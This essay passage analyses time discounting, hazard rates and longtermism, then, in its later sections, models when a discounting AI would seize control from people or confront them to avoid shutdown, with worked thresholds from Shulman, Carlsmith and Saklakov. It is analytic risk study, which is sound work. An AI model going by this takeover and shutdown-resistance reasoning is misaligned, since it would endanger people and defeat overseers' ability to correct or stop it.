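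This reply defeats the argument from fast minds, provided that the sleeper can trust whoever stays awake. Sleep is still risky, because hazards continue while the sleeper's clock is stopped. With a hazard rate of r a year and resources growing as t³, the best time to wake is after about 3/r years, or 3,000 years at r = 0.1%. Nor could anyone sleep and wake forever. Physicists once proposed that a civilisation could do unlimited computing with limited energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. Sandberg and Manheim explain that the accelerating expansion of the universe rules this out, because it keeps the temperature above a fixed minimum, so correcting errors always uses energy.

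A subjective clock suits an agent that cares about everyone badly, because colonies running at different speeds would have different clocks. Settlers travelling at 99% of light speed would also age about one year for every seven that passed at home. There is no better reason to use one of these clocks than another to set the discount for the whole population. If the agent uses calendar time instead, the discount rate ρ stays the same whatever the speed of thought, and faster minds are just another gain in efficiency. At a 1% annual rate, a 100-fold gain offsets 460 years of delay.

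Shulman added that he wouldn't want to pause his own clock in this way. If happy strangers he will never meet come to fill distant galaxies, he doesn't care whether this happens in five years or in a billion. He does care about them, but his concern doesn't keep growing in proportion to their number. He thinks time discounting is a bad way to represent this kind of concern. As one example, he notes that physics might allow endless exponential growth, perhaps through the creation of new universes. This possibility doesn't motivate him without limit, as it would an agent whose discount rate was lower than the growth rate.

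The two kinds of concern give different answers in simple cases. An agent with a 1% discount rate and no bound cares almost ten billion times as much about 10^20 happy strangers next year as about 10^10 of them, while Shulman might care only slightly more. If the 10^10 strangers live 1,000 years from now, the discounter gives them less than a 20,000th of the weight of people alive today, while Shulman gives them as much weight as if they lived next year. Someone who adopts a discount rate only to keep enormous numbers from dominating their decisions will therefore still give those numbers too much weight when the people live soon, and will neglect modest numbers of people who live far in the future.

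Shulman is right about this, but bounded concern has an awkward result. If concern for strangers levels off as their number grows, the importance of rescuing one inhabited planet depends on how many people are flourishing elsewhere, including in galaxies the rescue can't affect. Discounting by date avoids this problem because it values each life regardless of how many others there are.

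## Uncertainty about discount rates, hazards and physics

A constant hazard works like a discount rate, so even someone who counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, will discount the future. The rate depends on the size of the hazard, which nobody knows.

Tarsney builds a model around this problem to test longtermism, the view that our choices matter mainly through their effects on the far future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, and he counts only the benefits after that point.

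### The cubic growth model

In Tarsney's units, the value of the research is

V = p × ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(s(t − t_L))] e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t_F,

where t counts years from the start of the far future, 1,000 years from now. The square bracket is what a surviving civilisation produces in year t, on Earth and around every star it has reached. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the difference the research made.

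Two kinds of event can end the benefit of the research. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so that from that date the universe would have had a civilisation anyway. The hazard rate r is the combined rate of both.

The function n(x) gives the number of stars within x light-years of Earth. It uses one density for the Milky Way and a much lower one for the surrounding supercluster:

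- up to 130,000 light-years, n(x) = (4π/3) d_G x³
- beyond that, n(x) = (4π/3) [d_G R³ + d_S (x³ − R³)], where R is 130,000 light-years

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Added chance that a civilisation exists in 1,000 years | 2 × 10^−14 |
| v_E | Yearly value on Earth | 600,000 units (6 billion healthy lives) |
| v_S | Yearly value per settled star | 30,000 units (300 million healthy lives) |
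| s | Settlement speed | 10% of light speed |
| t_L | Start of settlement | 1,000 years from now |
| t_F | End of the model | 10^14 years |
| d_G | Stars per cubic light-year, Milky Way | 2.2 × 10^−5 |
| d_S | Stars per cubic light-year, supercluster | 2.9 × 10^−10 |

Tarsney's figure for p comes from a deliberately pessimistic calculation. He assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for 1,000 years on survival, about 10^16 hours, it could raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of that total, and 1% of that fraction gives p = 2 × 10^−14. He also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which makes p about 10^−7, five million times higher.

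The 300 million people per star are his "Space Opera" scenario, in which people like us live on planets like ours. His "Dyson Spheres" scenario uses Bostrom's figure of 10^25 simulated lives per star. (Tarsney converts this to 10^20 units a year. Dividing by 10,000 actually gives 10^21, so his results for this scenario are ten times too cautious. The figures below keep his number.)

He doesn't choose a value for r. He thinks replacement civilisations arise at a rate of at most one in a million a year, and that the yearly risk of catastrophe is at most 1% today and probably no higher later. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of, a 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century, is equivalent to 0.69% a year. He sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10^−20. Published estimates of how often intelligent life arises elsewhere span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

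The hazard rate r also depends on what the money is for. Tarsney suggests that reforms to institutions or values are easier to undo than survival, and easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails. Their benefits therefore face a higher r, so different acts can warrant different discount rates even for the same future.

### What the model gives

| Hazard rate per year | Value of the research (public health = 1) | 99% of that value arrives within |
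|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 542 years |
| 0.1% | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 0.0135% | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 0.000001% | 450 billion | 1 billion years |

The research beats public health when the hazard rate is below about 0.0135% a year, or one event in 7,400 years. Tarsney puts this rate at the high end of plausible long-run hazards, though with room for reasonable doubt. Starting settlement 500 years later would lower the threshold only to 0.0133%.

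The value rises by a different factor at each step. At r = 1%, Earth supplies 97% of the value, because few civilisations last long enough to settle many stars. Between 0.01% and 0.001%, the stars supply most of it, and a tenfold fall in r raises the value 10,000-fold, as the 1/ρ⁴ formula for steady expansion predicts. The next tenfold fall raises it only about 1,400-fold, because the settlers have filled the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and must then cross mostly empty space.

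The model undercounts nearby stars. It averages the Milky Way's density over a huge sphere, most of which lies outside the disc. The result is about 180 times lower than the density near the Sun, which is roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. Tarsney acknowledges that this undercounts the stars reached early, and says that his assumption of instant development partly compensates. With the local density and a disc 2,000 light-years thick, the break-even hazard rises from 0.0135% to about 0.05%. The fourth power has the opposite effect here, limiting the rise in the threshold to less than fourfold even though the density is 180 times higher.

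Tarsney's other model, the steady state, assumes that nobody ever leaves the solar system. Value stays at its present level for up to 500 million years, when the brightening Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. The formula reduces to

V = p × v_E × (1 − e^(−r t_F))/r.

Even with no hazard, the research is worth only 6 units. It breaks even at a hazard rate of about 0.0000012% a year, or one event in 80 million years, which Tarsney thinks is very demanding for a civilisation confined to one star system. But this result also depends on his pessimistic inputs. If p is 10^−10 and the solar system supports 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the threshold rises to 0.6% a year.

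### When the discounting starts

Tarsney notes that plausible hazards are small compared with the rates in economic models. His main threshold of 0.0135% is less than a fifth of the median philosopher's pure time preference and 1/37 of the median economist's.

A pure time preference also applies from today, whereas Tarsney's hazard rate r applies only after the first 1,000 years. At 1% a year, discounting over those 1,000 years multiplies everything in the model by about 0.00005. The last column below applies the rate from today and treats the public health benefits as immediate. Tarsney gives the middle-column figures for the first, fourth and fifth rows, and the other figures in that column follow from his equations.

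| Scenario | Break-even rate, starting in 1,000 years | Break-even rate, starting today |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, 300 million people per star | 0.0135% | 0.013% |
| Settlement, 300 million people per star, p = 10^−7 | 6% | 0.34% |
| Settlement, 10^25 lives per star | above 10% | 1.65% |
| No settlement | 0.0000012% | 0.0000012% |
| No settlement, p = 10^−10, 100 times Earth's present value | 0.6% | 0.14% |

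Someone with a discount rate of 0.075%, the median among philosophers, would choose the research in three of the five scenarios. With the median economist's rate of 0.5%, they would choose it only if each star supports 10^25 lives, and with a rate above 1.65% they would never choose it.

These comparisons leave out the research's effects in the first 1,000 years. In their critique of Tarsney's paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry point out that an extinction soon would also cut short the lives of everyone now alive. If 7 billion people have 40 years left on average, that is a loss of 280 billion years of life. (They print 28 billion by mistake.) If p is 10^−7 and the catastrophe would otherwise have come soon, the research saves 28,000 years of life on average, nearly three times as many as public health saves, without counting anyone in the far future. At Tarsney's own p, it saves about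 two days on average.

Their main complaint concerns the same 1,000 years. The model addresses doubts about whether our actions can have lasting effects, yet it starts with an effect that has already lasted 1,000 years and applies hazards only after that. They raise this objection through a sceptic in an invented dialogue. Tarsney can reply that p already includes the difficulty, because it measures the change in the chance of surviving those 1,000 years, and he made it tiny. But the sceptic can still question the size of p, which Tarsney supports with little more than the assumption that all of humanity's effort would change that chance by one percentage point.

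### What uncertainty does to the result

Each result so far depends on a single value of r. Tarsney argues that using a single value is a mistake, because an agent that maximises expected value has to average payoffs over every possible value of r, and a small chance of a very safe future can account for most of that average.

He sets minimum probabilities rather than full probability distributions, since the answer would then depend on guesses about the distributions' tails. He argues that anyone who went below these minimums would be overconfident. He gives interstellar settlement at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever happening. If it does, he gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hazard rate of 0.0001% or less, 1 in 100 to settlement at 80% of light speed or more, and 1 in a million to Dyson spheres. The remaining probability goes to the steady state and a hazard rate of 0.1%.

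| Possibilities included | Combined probability | Value of the research (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 10^−3 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and fast ships | 10^−5 | 0.000014 |
| Settlement and a low hazard | 10^−6 | 47 |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 10^−9 | 1,100 |
| Settlement, a low hazard and Dyson spheres | 10^−12 | 160 billion |

Thornley uses the example in the last row, in *Summary*, to show how strongly the average favours longtermism. Faster ships add little by comparison, because an eightfold increase in speed can raise the value at most 512-fold, while cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.0001% raises it more than 100 billion-fold.

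Tarsney says that these probabilities are judgements. An anonymous reviewer of his paper thought that the chance of Dyson spheres or of such fast ships might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make any payoff in the table negligible in expectation. Tarsney considers that overconfident, since both seem feasible with known physics.

The Dyson sphere rows also depend on a more doubtful assumption, that settled stars have an average value of at least zero in every other case. If they might be full of suffering, the average could be much lower or even negative. Friedman and colleagues argue that Tarsney's assumption about the value of settling space biases his results upward. Tarsney raises the possibility that civilisations drift between good and bad conditions, which would make the expected value of preserving one close to zero. He replies that the good and the bad would have to cancel almost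 exactly, which seems an unlikely coincidence. This addresses the worry that the value is zero, but the value could still be negative.

### Why averaging favours the lowest rate

Averaging over rates has a general effect that doesn't depend on Tarsney's inputs. The economist Martin Weitzman made the argument famous in the case of interest rates. Someone who is unsure of the rate should average the discount factors, not the rates themselves. If rate ρ₁ has probability q₁ and rate ρ₂ has probability q₂, the expected weight on year t is

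q₁ e^(−ρ₁t) + q₂ e^(−ρ₂t).

The term with the higher rate shrinks faster, so after long enough only the lower rate matters.

If there is a 99% chance that the discount rate is 5% and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%, the average rate is 4.95%, which would give the year 3000 a weight of around 10^−21. Averaging the discount factors instead gives a weight of about 0.004, nearly all of it from the 1% chance of the low rate. The expected weight falls as it would at a constant rate of 4.2% over the first century, 0.56% over the first thousand years and 0.15% over the first ten thousand. After 94 years, the low rate provides more than half of the expected weight.

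For hazards, this happens because the dangerous possible worlds die out quickly. If 99% of worlds start out dangerous and 1% safe, almost every world that still exists after 1,000 years is a safe one. Tarsney describes the same effect as a form of learning, since a long time without a cancelling event is evidence that such events are rare.

How much the low rate dominates depends on how value grows. In a world that never changes, a rate's contribution is its probability divided by ρ, and the 1% chance of the low rate contributes only about half as much as the 99% chance of the high one. In steady cubic expansion the contribution is the probability divided by ρ⁴. The ratio becomes

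(0.01/0.001⁴) ÷ (0.99/0.05⁴) ≈ 63,000,

so the 1% chance counts for about 60,000 times as much as the other 99%.

More realistic geometry lowers this ratio, but not by enough to change the conclusion. With ships at light speed, the thinness of the Milky Way's disc removes 55% of the value at a 0.1% discount rate and hardly any at 5%, which cuts the ratio to about 28,000. With ships at a tenth of light speed, the disc matters little, but the Sun, if fully used from the start, more than doubles the total at 5%, which again gives a ratio of about 28,000. Starting a century late multiplies the ratio by 134, because delay removes far more value at the higher rate.

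Geometry matters more when the possible rates are even lower. Under uniform cubic growth, a one in 10,000 chance that the rate is 0.01% is worth 100 times as much as the 1% chance that it is 0.1%. With light-speed ships in the real disc, it is worth about 11 times as much.

If the stars went on forever at the same density, someone who spread their probability evenly over all rates from zero to 1%, for example, would get an infinite expected value, because 1/ρ⁴ grows too fast near zero for the average to be finite. The average is finite only if the probability density falls off faster than ρ³ as ρ approaches zero. In the actual universe the total stays finite, because ships can reach only so many galaxies and stars burn out. So for someone whose range of rates includes zero, the answer depends mostly on the limits of the reachable universe, and hardly at all on the rates they consider most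 likely.

### Uncertain about what?

The averaging argument is strongest for hazards. Whether a civilisation suffers a fatal catastrophe once in 1,000 years or once in a million is a question of fact, and an expected value is an average over the possible answers to such questions.

Whether to adopt a pure time preference is a moral question, so doubts about it need different treatment from doubts about hazards or physics. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people, but concedes that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view out of hand. Someone 99% confident in Lloyd's view could still ask how the remaining 1% chance that it is wrong should affect their decisions.

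Averaging requires a common scale for the competing views, which neither view supplies. One natural scale counts a year of happy life today equally on both. The patient view then assigns far more value to the future, and with cubic expansion the 60,000-fold ratio applies. Another scale counts the whole future equally on both, so each view has influence in proportion to its probability and the impatient one outweighs the patient one by 99 to 1. Tarsney observes that any scale that looks sensible in small, everyday choices will tend to let views with astronomical stakes dominate the others. He also notes that philosophers dispute whether to average over moral views at all. Some think people should act on the view they find most convincing, in which case a 1% chance of being wrong about discounting would not affect their choice.

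The averaging argument doesn't apply to an agent whose discount rate is part of what it wants. A maximiser built to discount at 5% isn't uncertain whether 5% is correct. It can still be uncertain about hazards and average over those, but its total rate then approaches 5% plus the lowest possible hazard rate, so it never falls below 5%.

Outside observers may not know the agent's discount rate, and it's easy to misapply the averaging argument here. If they think there is a 1% chance that it discounts at 0.1% and a 99% chance that it discounts at 5%, the agent is either very patient or impatient, and in neither case does it behave according to the average. The observers may still need to worry mostly about the low rate, but only if the patient agent would do much more harm or good than the impatient one.

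### A small chance of endless growth

An agent with a fixed discount rate can still be uncertain about growth. The case for ignoring the distant future assumes, based on current physics, that resources can't grow exponentially for ever. In his comment on *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, Shulman mentioned that this assumption might fail if civilisations can create new "baby" universes, or if our world is a simulation inside a universe with different physics. Goetz, who rejected other ways of making the future matter, added this loophole to his post and credited Shulman.

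Suppose that there is a probability q that value can grow at rate g for ever. The expected discounted value of year t is then at least

q × e^((g − ρ)t).

If g is greater than ρ, this grows without limit, however small q is, and the sum over all years is infinite. A small q only postpones the date when the possibility dominates the sum, and not by much. At 3% growth and a 1% discount rate, a one in 10^30 chance of endless growth has an expected discounted value per year that exceeds the present world's yearly value after about 3,450 years. For a chance of one in 10^100, this takes about 11,500 years.

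The argument also works with finite quantities. Ten thousand years of growth at 3%, discounted at 1%, multiplies value by about 10^87. Even a one in 10^60 chance that such growth is possible would be worth 10^27 times as much as the present.

This argument requires growth faster than the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, a probability q of endless 3% growth is worth only 50q years of present value, which is negligible when q is small. But to dismiss the argument, an agent would have to be certain that growth above 5% can't continue forever, and it's hard to see how anyone could be certain if physics is in doubt. Sandberg and Manheim's argument that value must be finite doesn't provide that certainty, because it explicitly assumes that current physics isn't badly wrong.

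Shulman credits the general point to Bostrom's work on astronomical waste and infinite ethics. If discounting is meant to stop cost-benefit analysis from requiring huge sacrifices for future people, it fails when growth is uncertain. An agent that discounts at 1% is committed to sacrificing almost anything for a slightly better chance of endless growth. Shulman himself does not feel compelled to make such sacrifices, because his concern for distant strangers is bounded.

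### When every option has infinite value

Infinite expected values also make it hard to compare options. If every available act leaves some chance of endless growth, every act has infinite expected value. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls a closely related problem "infinitarian paralysis". Modern cosmology suggests that the universe probably contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, no finite act can change the total, and a theory that judges acts by the total must treat causing a famine and ending one as equally good.

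He lists discounting among the possible remedies. Discounting by date would help if the infinity came only from endless time, but it can't help if infinitely many people are alive now in other parts of space, because they all have the same weight and their total is still infinite.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, favour comparing options by their differences. If one option gives a series of people welfare of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on for ever, and another gives the same people 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, both totals are infinite, but the options differ only for the first three people. The first option is worse by one for the first person and better by one for each of the next two, so it is better by one overall. Whenever an act affects only a finite region, the rest of the universe cancels out and the differences can be added as usual.

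Endless growth is the exception, because then the effects are infinite too. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that improbable physical scenarios of this kind create "substantial unresolved problems". Their rule does cover probabilities, but its answer is extreme. If one act makes endless growth even slightly more likely than another does, the difference between them is infinite, so the rule prefers the first act whatever finite loss it causes. This holds for a discounter whose rate is below the growth rate as well as for someone who doesn't discount at all.

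### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

This reasoning lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do, which philosophers call fanaticism. Many see it as a sign that something is wrong with expected value. Bostrom requires any acceptable solution to his paralysis problem to avoid fanaticism, because theories that always put infinite goods first have strongly counterintuitive consequences.

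He also describes a reply that only some agents can use. A person faced with Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal life in Heaven outweighs every earthly pleasure, can say that they don't want Heaven infinitely much. Someone whose discount rate describes their own preferences can answer Shulman's loophole in the same way, but only if they give up the claim that they maximise an unlimited sum of discounted welfare. A person who believes that the value of the world is the sum of its parts can't use this reply, because the sum is infinite whatever they want.

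One alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any particular threshold seems arbitrary. The result also depends on which probability the threshold applies to. Someone might assign baby universes a probability of 1 in 1,000, but at Tarsney's figure for p, the chance that $1 million makes the difference between a civilisation that creates them and no civilisation at all is only 2 × 10^−17.

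Tarsney suggests measuring how far a decision depends on such long shots by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to the same small probability at each end, and seeing how much must be removed before the decision changes. On his cautious figures, the advantage of reducing extinction risk could depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10^−18 or less. If p is instead about 10^−7, and settlement, fast ships, low hazards and vast numbers of lives per star are each more likely than not, a sceptic might have to ignore probabilities of 10^−8 or more. Many ordinary safety decisions depend on smaller risks than people expect, but it's not clear where the threshold for fanaticism should be, and Tarsney doesn't offer one.

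In his more developed view, Tarsney compares options by their whole range of possible outcomes. One option dominates another if, for every level of total value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. An agent may ignore small probabilities only when doing so doesn't lead it to choose a dominated option. Because everyone is very uncertain how much value exists elsewhere in the world, a long shot with a higher expected value can dominate a safe choice. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough that even people who reject fanaticism must give priority to reducing existential risk when it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline and says that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

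He concludes that the difficulty of influencing the far future is a serious but not fatal objection to longtermism. People who accept expected value without reservation should be longtermists, because even small probabilities of settlement, safety and vast populations are enough. But on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism depends heavily on minuscule probabilities, and he doesn't claim to have resolved that worry. He also finds some reason to care about thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. At a hazard of 0.001% a year, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years, when ships travelling at a tenth of light speed are still inside the Milky Way.

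## Whether the next few centuries justify drastic action

Goetz thought that an AI that discounts the future wouldn't kill most of humanity to protect a distant future. But with fast industrial growth, a prize worth billions of present worlds, even at a 10% discount rate, could be only decades away. This doesn't settle whether the agent should take drastic action, because such action imposes losses now and may fail, and a peaceful future might deliver much of the same value.

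### The condition for acting

For a maximiser, the choice depends on four quantities:

- V is the discounted value of controlling future resources, in years of present welfare.
- σ is the share of V that the agent expects without drastic action.
- p is the chance that drastic action succeeds (Tarsney used the same letter for something else).
- C is the discounted loss that drastic action imposes now, whether or not it succeeds.

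Cooperation is worth σV. If failure leaves nothing, drastic action is worth pV − C on average. The agent acts if pV − C is greater than σV, which means

p > σ + C/V.

σ and C depend on the agent's values. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare includes in σ all the value that other people would create, allowing for the chance that they ruin things, and includes every death and injury in C. An AI that cares only about some unrelated goal includes in σ whatever it could earn or receive peacefully, and in C only its own expenses, so its C might be close to zero.

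If the peaceful and seized futures arrive at the same dates, a higher discount rate reduces their values by the same proportion and leaves σ unchanged. The rate then affects the condition only by raising C/V, since C falls now and V lies in the future. Discounting therefore restrains the agent only when it brings V close to C.

### One agent at two growth rates

Suppose an agent discounts welfare at 5% a year and expects that people, if left in charge, would achieve 60% of the value it could achieve by running the world itself. If it tried to seize control by force, it would have a 65% chance of success. The struggle would halve the world's welfare for 14 years, which after discounting is a loss of about five years of welfare at the present level.

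If the economy grows at 3% a year, V is about 50 years of present welfare and C/V is 10%, so the agent would need a 70% chance of success to prefer seizure. It prefers to cooperate, because cooperation is worth 30 years of present welfare and seizure is worth 27.5.

If the economy doubles every year instead, V is about 4 × 10^13 years and C/V is around one part in ten trillion. The agent now needs only a 60% chance, so it seizes control. Its expected gain is about two trillion years of present welfare, and the 14 terrible years make no practical difference to this figure.

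| Share expected from cooperation (σ) | Chance of success needed, 3% growth | Chance needed, yearly doubling | What the agent does with a 65% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 5% | Seizes control in both cases |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | Seizes control in both cases |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | Cooperates under slow growth, seizes control under fast growth |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | Cooperates in both cases |

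The growth rate changes the decision only if σ is between 55% and 65%. Outside that range, the decision depends on how σ compares with the chance of success. Under fast growth, an agent that expects 90% of the value from cooperation needs a better than 90% chance of success to justify fighting, however large V is.

These figures assume that failure destroys everything. But a welfare maximiser that tries to seize control and loses might leave people free to build the future they would have built anyway. Failure is then worth about as much as cooperation, apart from C, and the condition becomes

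p > (C/V)/(1 − σ).

If σ is 60%, drastic action needs only a 25% chance of success to be justified under slow growth, and almost any chance is enough under fast growth. An agent that wants the future to go well, whether or not it survives to see it, has less to lose from a failed attempt than one that wants to survive.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the restraint further. If the agent gives yearly doubling a 1% chance, its expected V is about 4 × 10^11 years and C/V is again negligible. A chance of about one in a trillion would double the V of the slow-growth case, though critics of fanaticism would have the agent ignore probabilities this small. Diminishing returns strengthen the restraint. On the earlier figures, if value is logarithmic in resources, yearly doubling gives a V of about 100 years and the cost of the struggle adds five percentage points to the threshold.

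### How high the discount rate must be

To see when discounting restrains an agent, suppose drastic action has a much larger cost, equal to losing the whole present world forever, or 1/ρ years of present welfare. If the economy produces value in proportion to its size as it grows towards the ceiling, C/V depends only on the ratio of the discount rate to the growth rate.

| Discount rate as a multiple of the growth rate (ρ/g) | C/V when the action costs the whole present world |
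|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |

When the discount rate ρ is above the growth rate g, C/V is close to 1 − g/ρ. At 3% growth, a 6% discount rate adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success that the agent needs. With yearly doubling, the same increase requires a discount rate of about 139% a year. The agent from the first example, with its 5% rate, would add far less than a billionth of a percentage point to its threshold, even if its plan sacrificed the whole present world.

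Anyone relying on an agent's impatience to make it safe therefore needs to know how fast the economy could grow under its control. A discount rate that would make seizing control pointless in an economy like today's gives no protection once machines can build more machines and the economy can grow much faster.

### The price of delay

Because delay shrinks V, a discounter will make sacrifices for speed, such as accepting more risk of catastrophe. Losing 1% of V to that risk is as bad as waiting about 1/(100ρ) years, which is one year at a 1% discount rate and about ten weeks at 5%.

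Bostrom, who doesn't discount, estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figure for how fast the affectable universe is shrinking gives a similar answer, since at that rate losing 1% of it would take about 50 million years.

The difference affects how long a cautious developer would work on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that starting an industrial explosion today carries a 20% risk of ending everything, and that research halves this risk every five years. It pays to keep waiting as long as another year's research raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than a year's discounting takes away. If R is the remaining risk, waiting stops when

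0.139 × R/(1 − R) = ρ,

where 0.139 is the yearly rate at which a quantity that halves every five years declines.

| Discount rate | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Best time to start | Risk accepted | Value left after a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 24 years from now | 0.7% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 13 years | 3.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 1 year | 8 years | 6.7% | 82% |
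| 2% | 6 months | 3 years | 13% | 67% |
| 5% | 10 weeks | Now | 20% | 37% |

At any discount rate above about 3.5%, the developer starts at once and accepts the full 20% risk. A developer that didn't discount, and for whom the only loss from waiting was that the reachable universe shrinks, would wait about 135 years if the research kept reducing the risk for that long.

Delay also lowers σ, which gives an impatient agent a stronger reason to override anyone who slows it down. Suppose cooperation would lead to the same future as before but 20 years later, perhaps because regulators insist on slow growth. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent in the fast-growth example then expects 22% of V from cooperation instead of 60%, so it would try to seize control even if it were much more likely to fail than succeed. At 0.1%, the same delay reduces σ only from 60% to 59%.

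An impatient agent also has less reason to wait for better odds. If waiting would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%, the wait is worthwhile for up to about 0.41/ρ years when C is small, which is 41 years at a 1% discount rate and eight years at 5%. Any yearly chance that people shut the agent down in the meantime adds to ρ and shortens the worthwhile wait further. A patient agent might therefore cooperate for decades before turning on anyone, while an impatient one would tend to act early, when it was more likely to fail.

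### When an AI would prefer conflict

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asks when these drives would lead an AI that is indifferent to people into conflict with them. His answer depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. An AI that could plausibly defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less of a threat than Omohundro's analysis of very powerful systems suggests, because it is less likely to win and therefore less likely to try.

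A lower p makes an AI both less likely to win a fight and less likely to start one. At σ = 30%, an indifferent AI with a 90% chance of winning fights, so the chance of a takeover is 90%. If its chance of winning falls to 25%, it doesn't fight, so the chance of a takeover is zero instead of 25%. Shulman therefore suggests two measures, both of which raise σ. One is to build systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and the other is to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get by winning.

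The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the choice down similarly in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He lists how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it wants the result of a successful one, its chance of success, its aversion to failing, and its inhibitions about the actions required. The inhibitions belong in C if the agent gives them finite weight. He also points out that the relevant prize is the world the agent would actually win. If an agent can take a kingdom only by destroying it, V should be the value of the ruins.

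Carlsmith says this matters only if the AI has what he calls an adequate temporal horizon, meaning that it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the new power to be useful. An AI with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a plan to rule the world that takes longer.

The classic arguments for AI risk often assume that an AI will care about everything that ever happens in the reachable universe, and Carlsmith considers this assumption a weak point. Training an AI to earn money over the next year doesn't directly support it. In a later essay, he writes that he knows of no strong argument that AIs with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, and that many useful tasks are short. But some tasks, such as helping a company grow for five years, need a longer horizon. An AI might also acquire an unlimited horizon by accident, for example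 by learning to minimise harm at any future date.

A fixed horizon and an exponential discount can lead to very different choices, even when they seem equally short-sighted. Suppose one agent counts the next ten years in full and ignores everything later, while another discounts at 10% a year. If output stays constant, both value the future at ten years of present output. If output doubles every year, the agent with the fixed horizon values the future at about 1,500 years of present output, and the discounter at more than two trillion. Because the discounter gives some weight to every later year, enough growth can always make up for its impatience. A fixed horizon limits the possible gain far more, though a ten-year horizon might still justify a takeover that could be completed in one year.

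### A model in which patience causes confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how an AI's patience affects its reasons to resist shutdown. In the model, the AI earns a constant reward at each time step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. At each step, people may shut it down permanently, with a fixed probability written h here. The AI can instead confront them at a one-time cost C, then collect the same reward forever with no risk of shutdown.

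If the reward is one unit a step, cooperation is worth

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)),

because each step's reward arrives only if nobody has shut the AI down. Confrontation uses up the first step and is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units of reward and confrontation is worth 99 minus C, the reward lost by confronting. The AI confronts if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it confronts only if C is less than about 3.7 steps' worth. If C is zero, the AI confronts whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + √h), where h is the chance of shutdown per step. This threshold is 0.91 when h is 1% and 0.99 when h is one in 10,000.

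The result fits the condition above. In continuous time, V is 1/ρ and cooperation is worth 1/(ρ + h), so σ is ρ/(ρ + h). With a 1% yearly chance of shutdown, σ is 83% at a 5% discount rate, 50% at 1% and 9% at 0.1%. A patient AI expects to lose most of what it values to shutdown, while an impatient one collects most of its reward before shutdown becomes likely. In this model, whether an AI is patient depends on how soon it expects people to turn it off. Saklakov calls an agent with γ = 0.99 "very far-sighted", but with daily steps its discount rate is about 370% a year.

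Saklakov's result depends on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time, the agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown would cooperate, because the expected value of confronting would be 49.5, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. The result also assumes that the cost of confrontation and the shutdown risk never change, so the AI either confronts immediately or never does. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could raise the chance of success or lower the cost.

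The model also leaves out growth, since the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before. This omission matters most for impatient agents. Saklakov finds that an AI with γ = 0.5 and an even chance of shutdown at each step doesn't confront even when confrontation carries no penalty. If taking over multiplied its reward by ten, though, it would give up as much as about 8.7 steps' worth of reward to do so. Saklakov's model describes an AI that fights to survive well, but it understates the motive of one that fights for resources.

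Saklakov also considers people who can respond to the AI. If both sides are rational and know each other's incentives, peace is stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. Otherwise, people will try to shut it down first. A discount rate can make fighting a loss for the AI when growth is slow, but under fast growth the loss has to come from something else.

### Impatient AIs and AIs that want little

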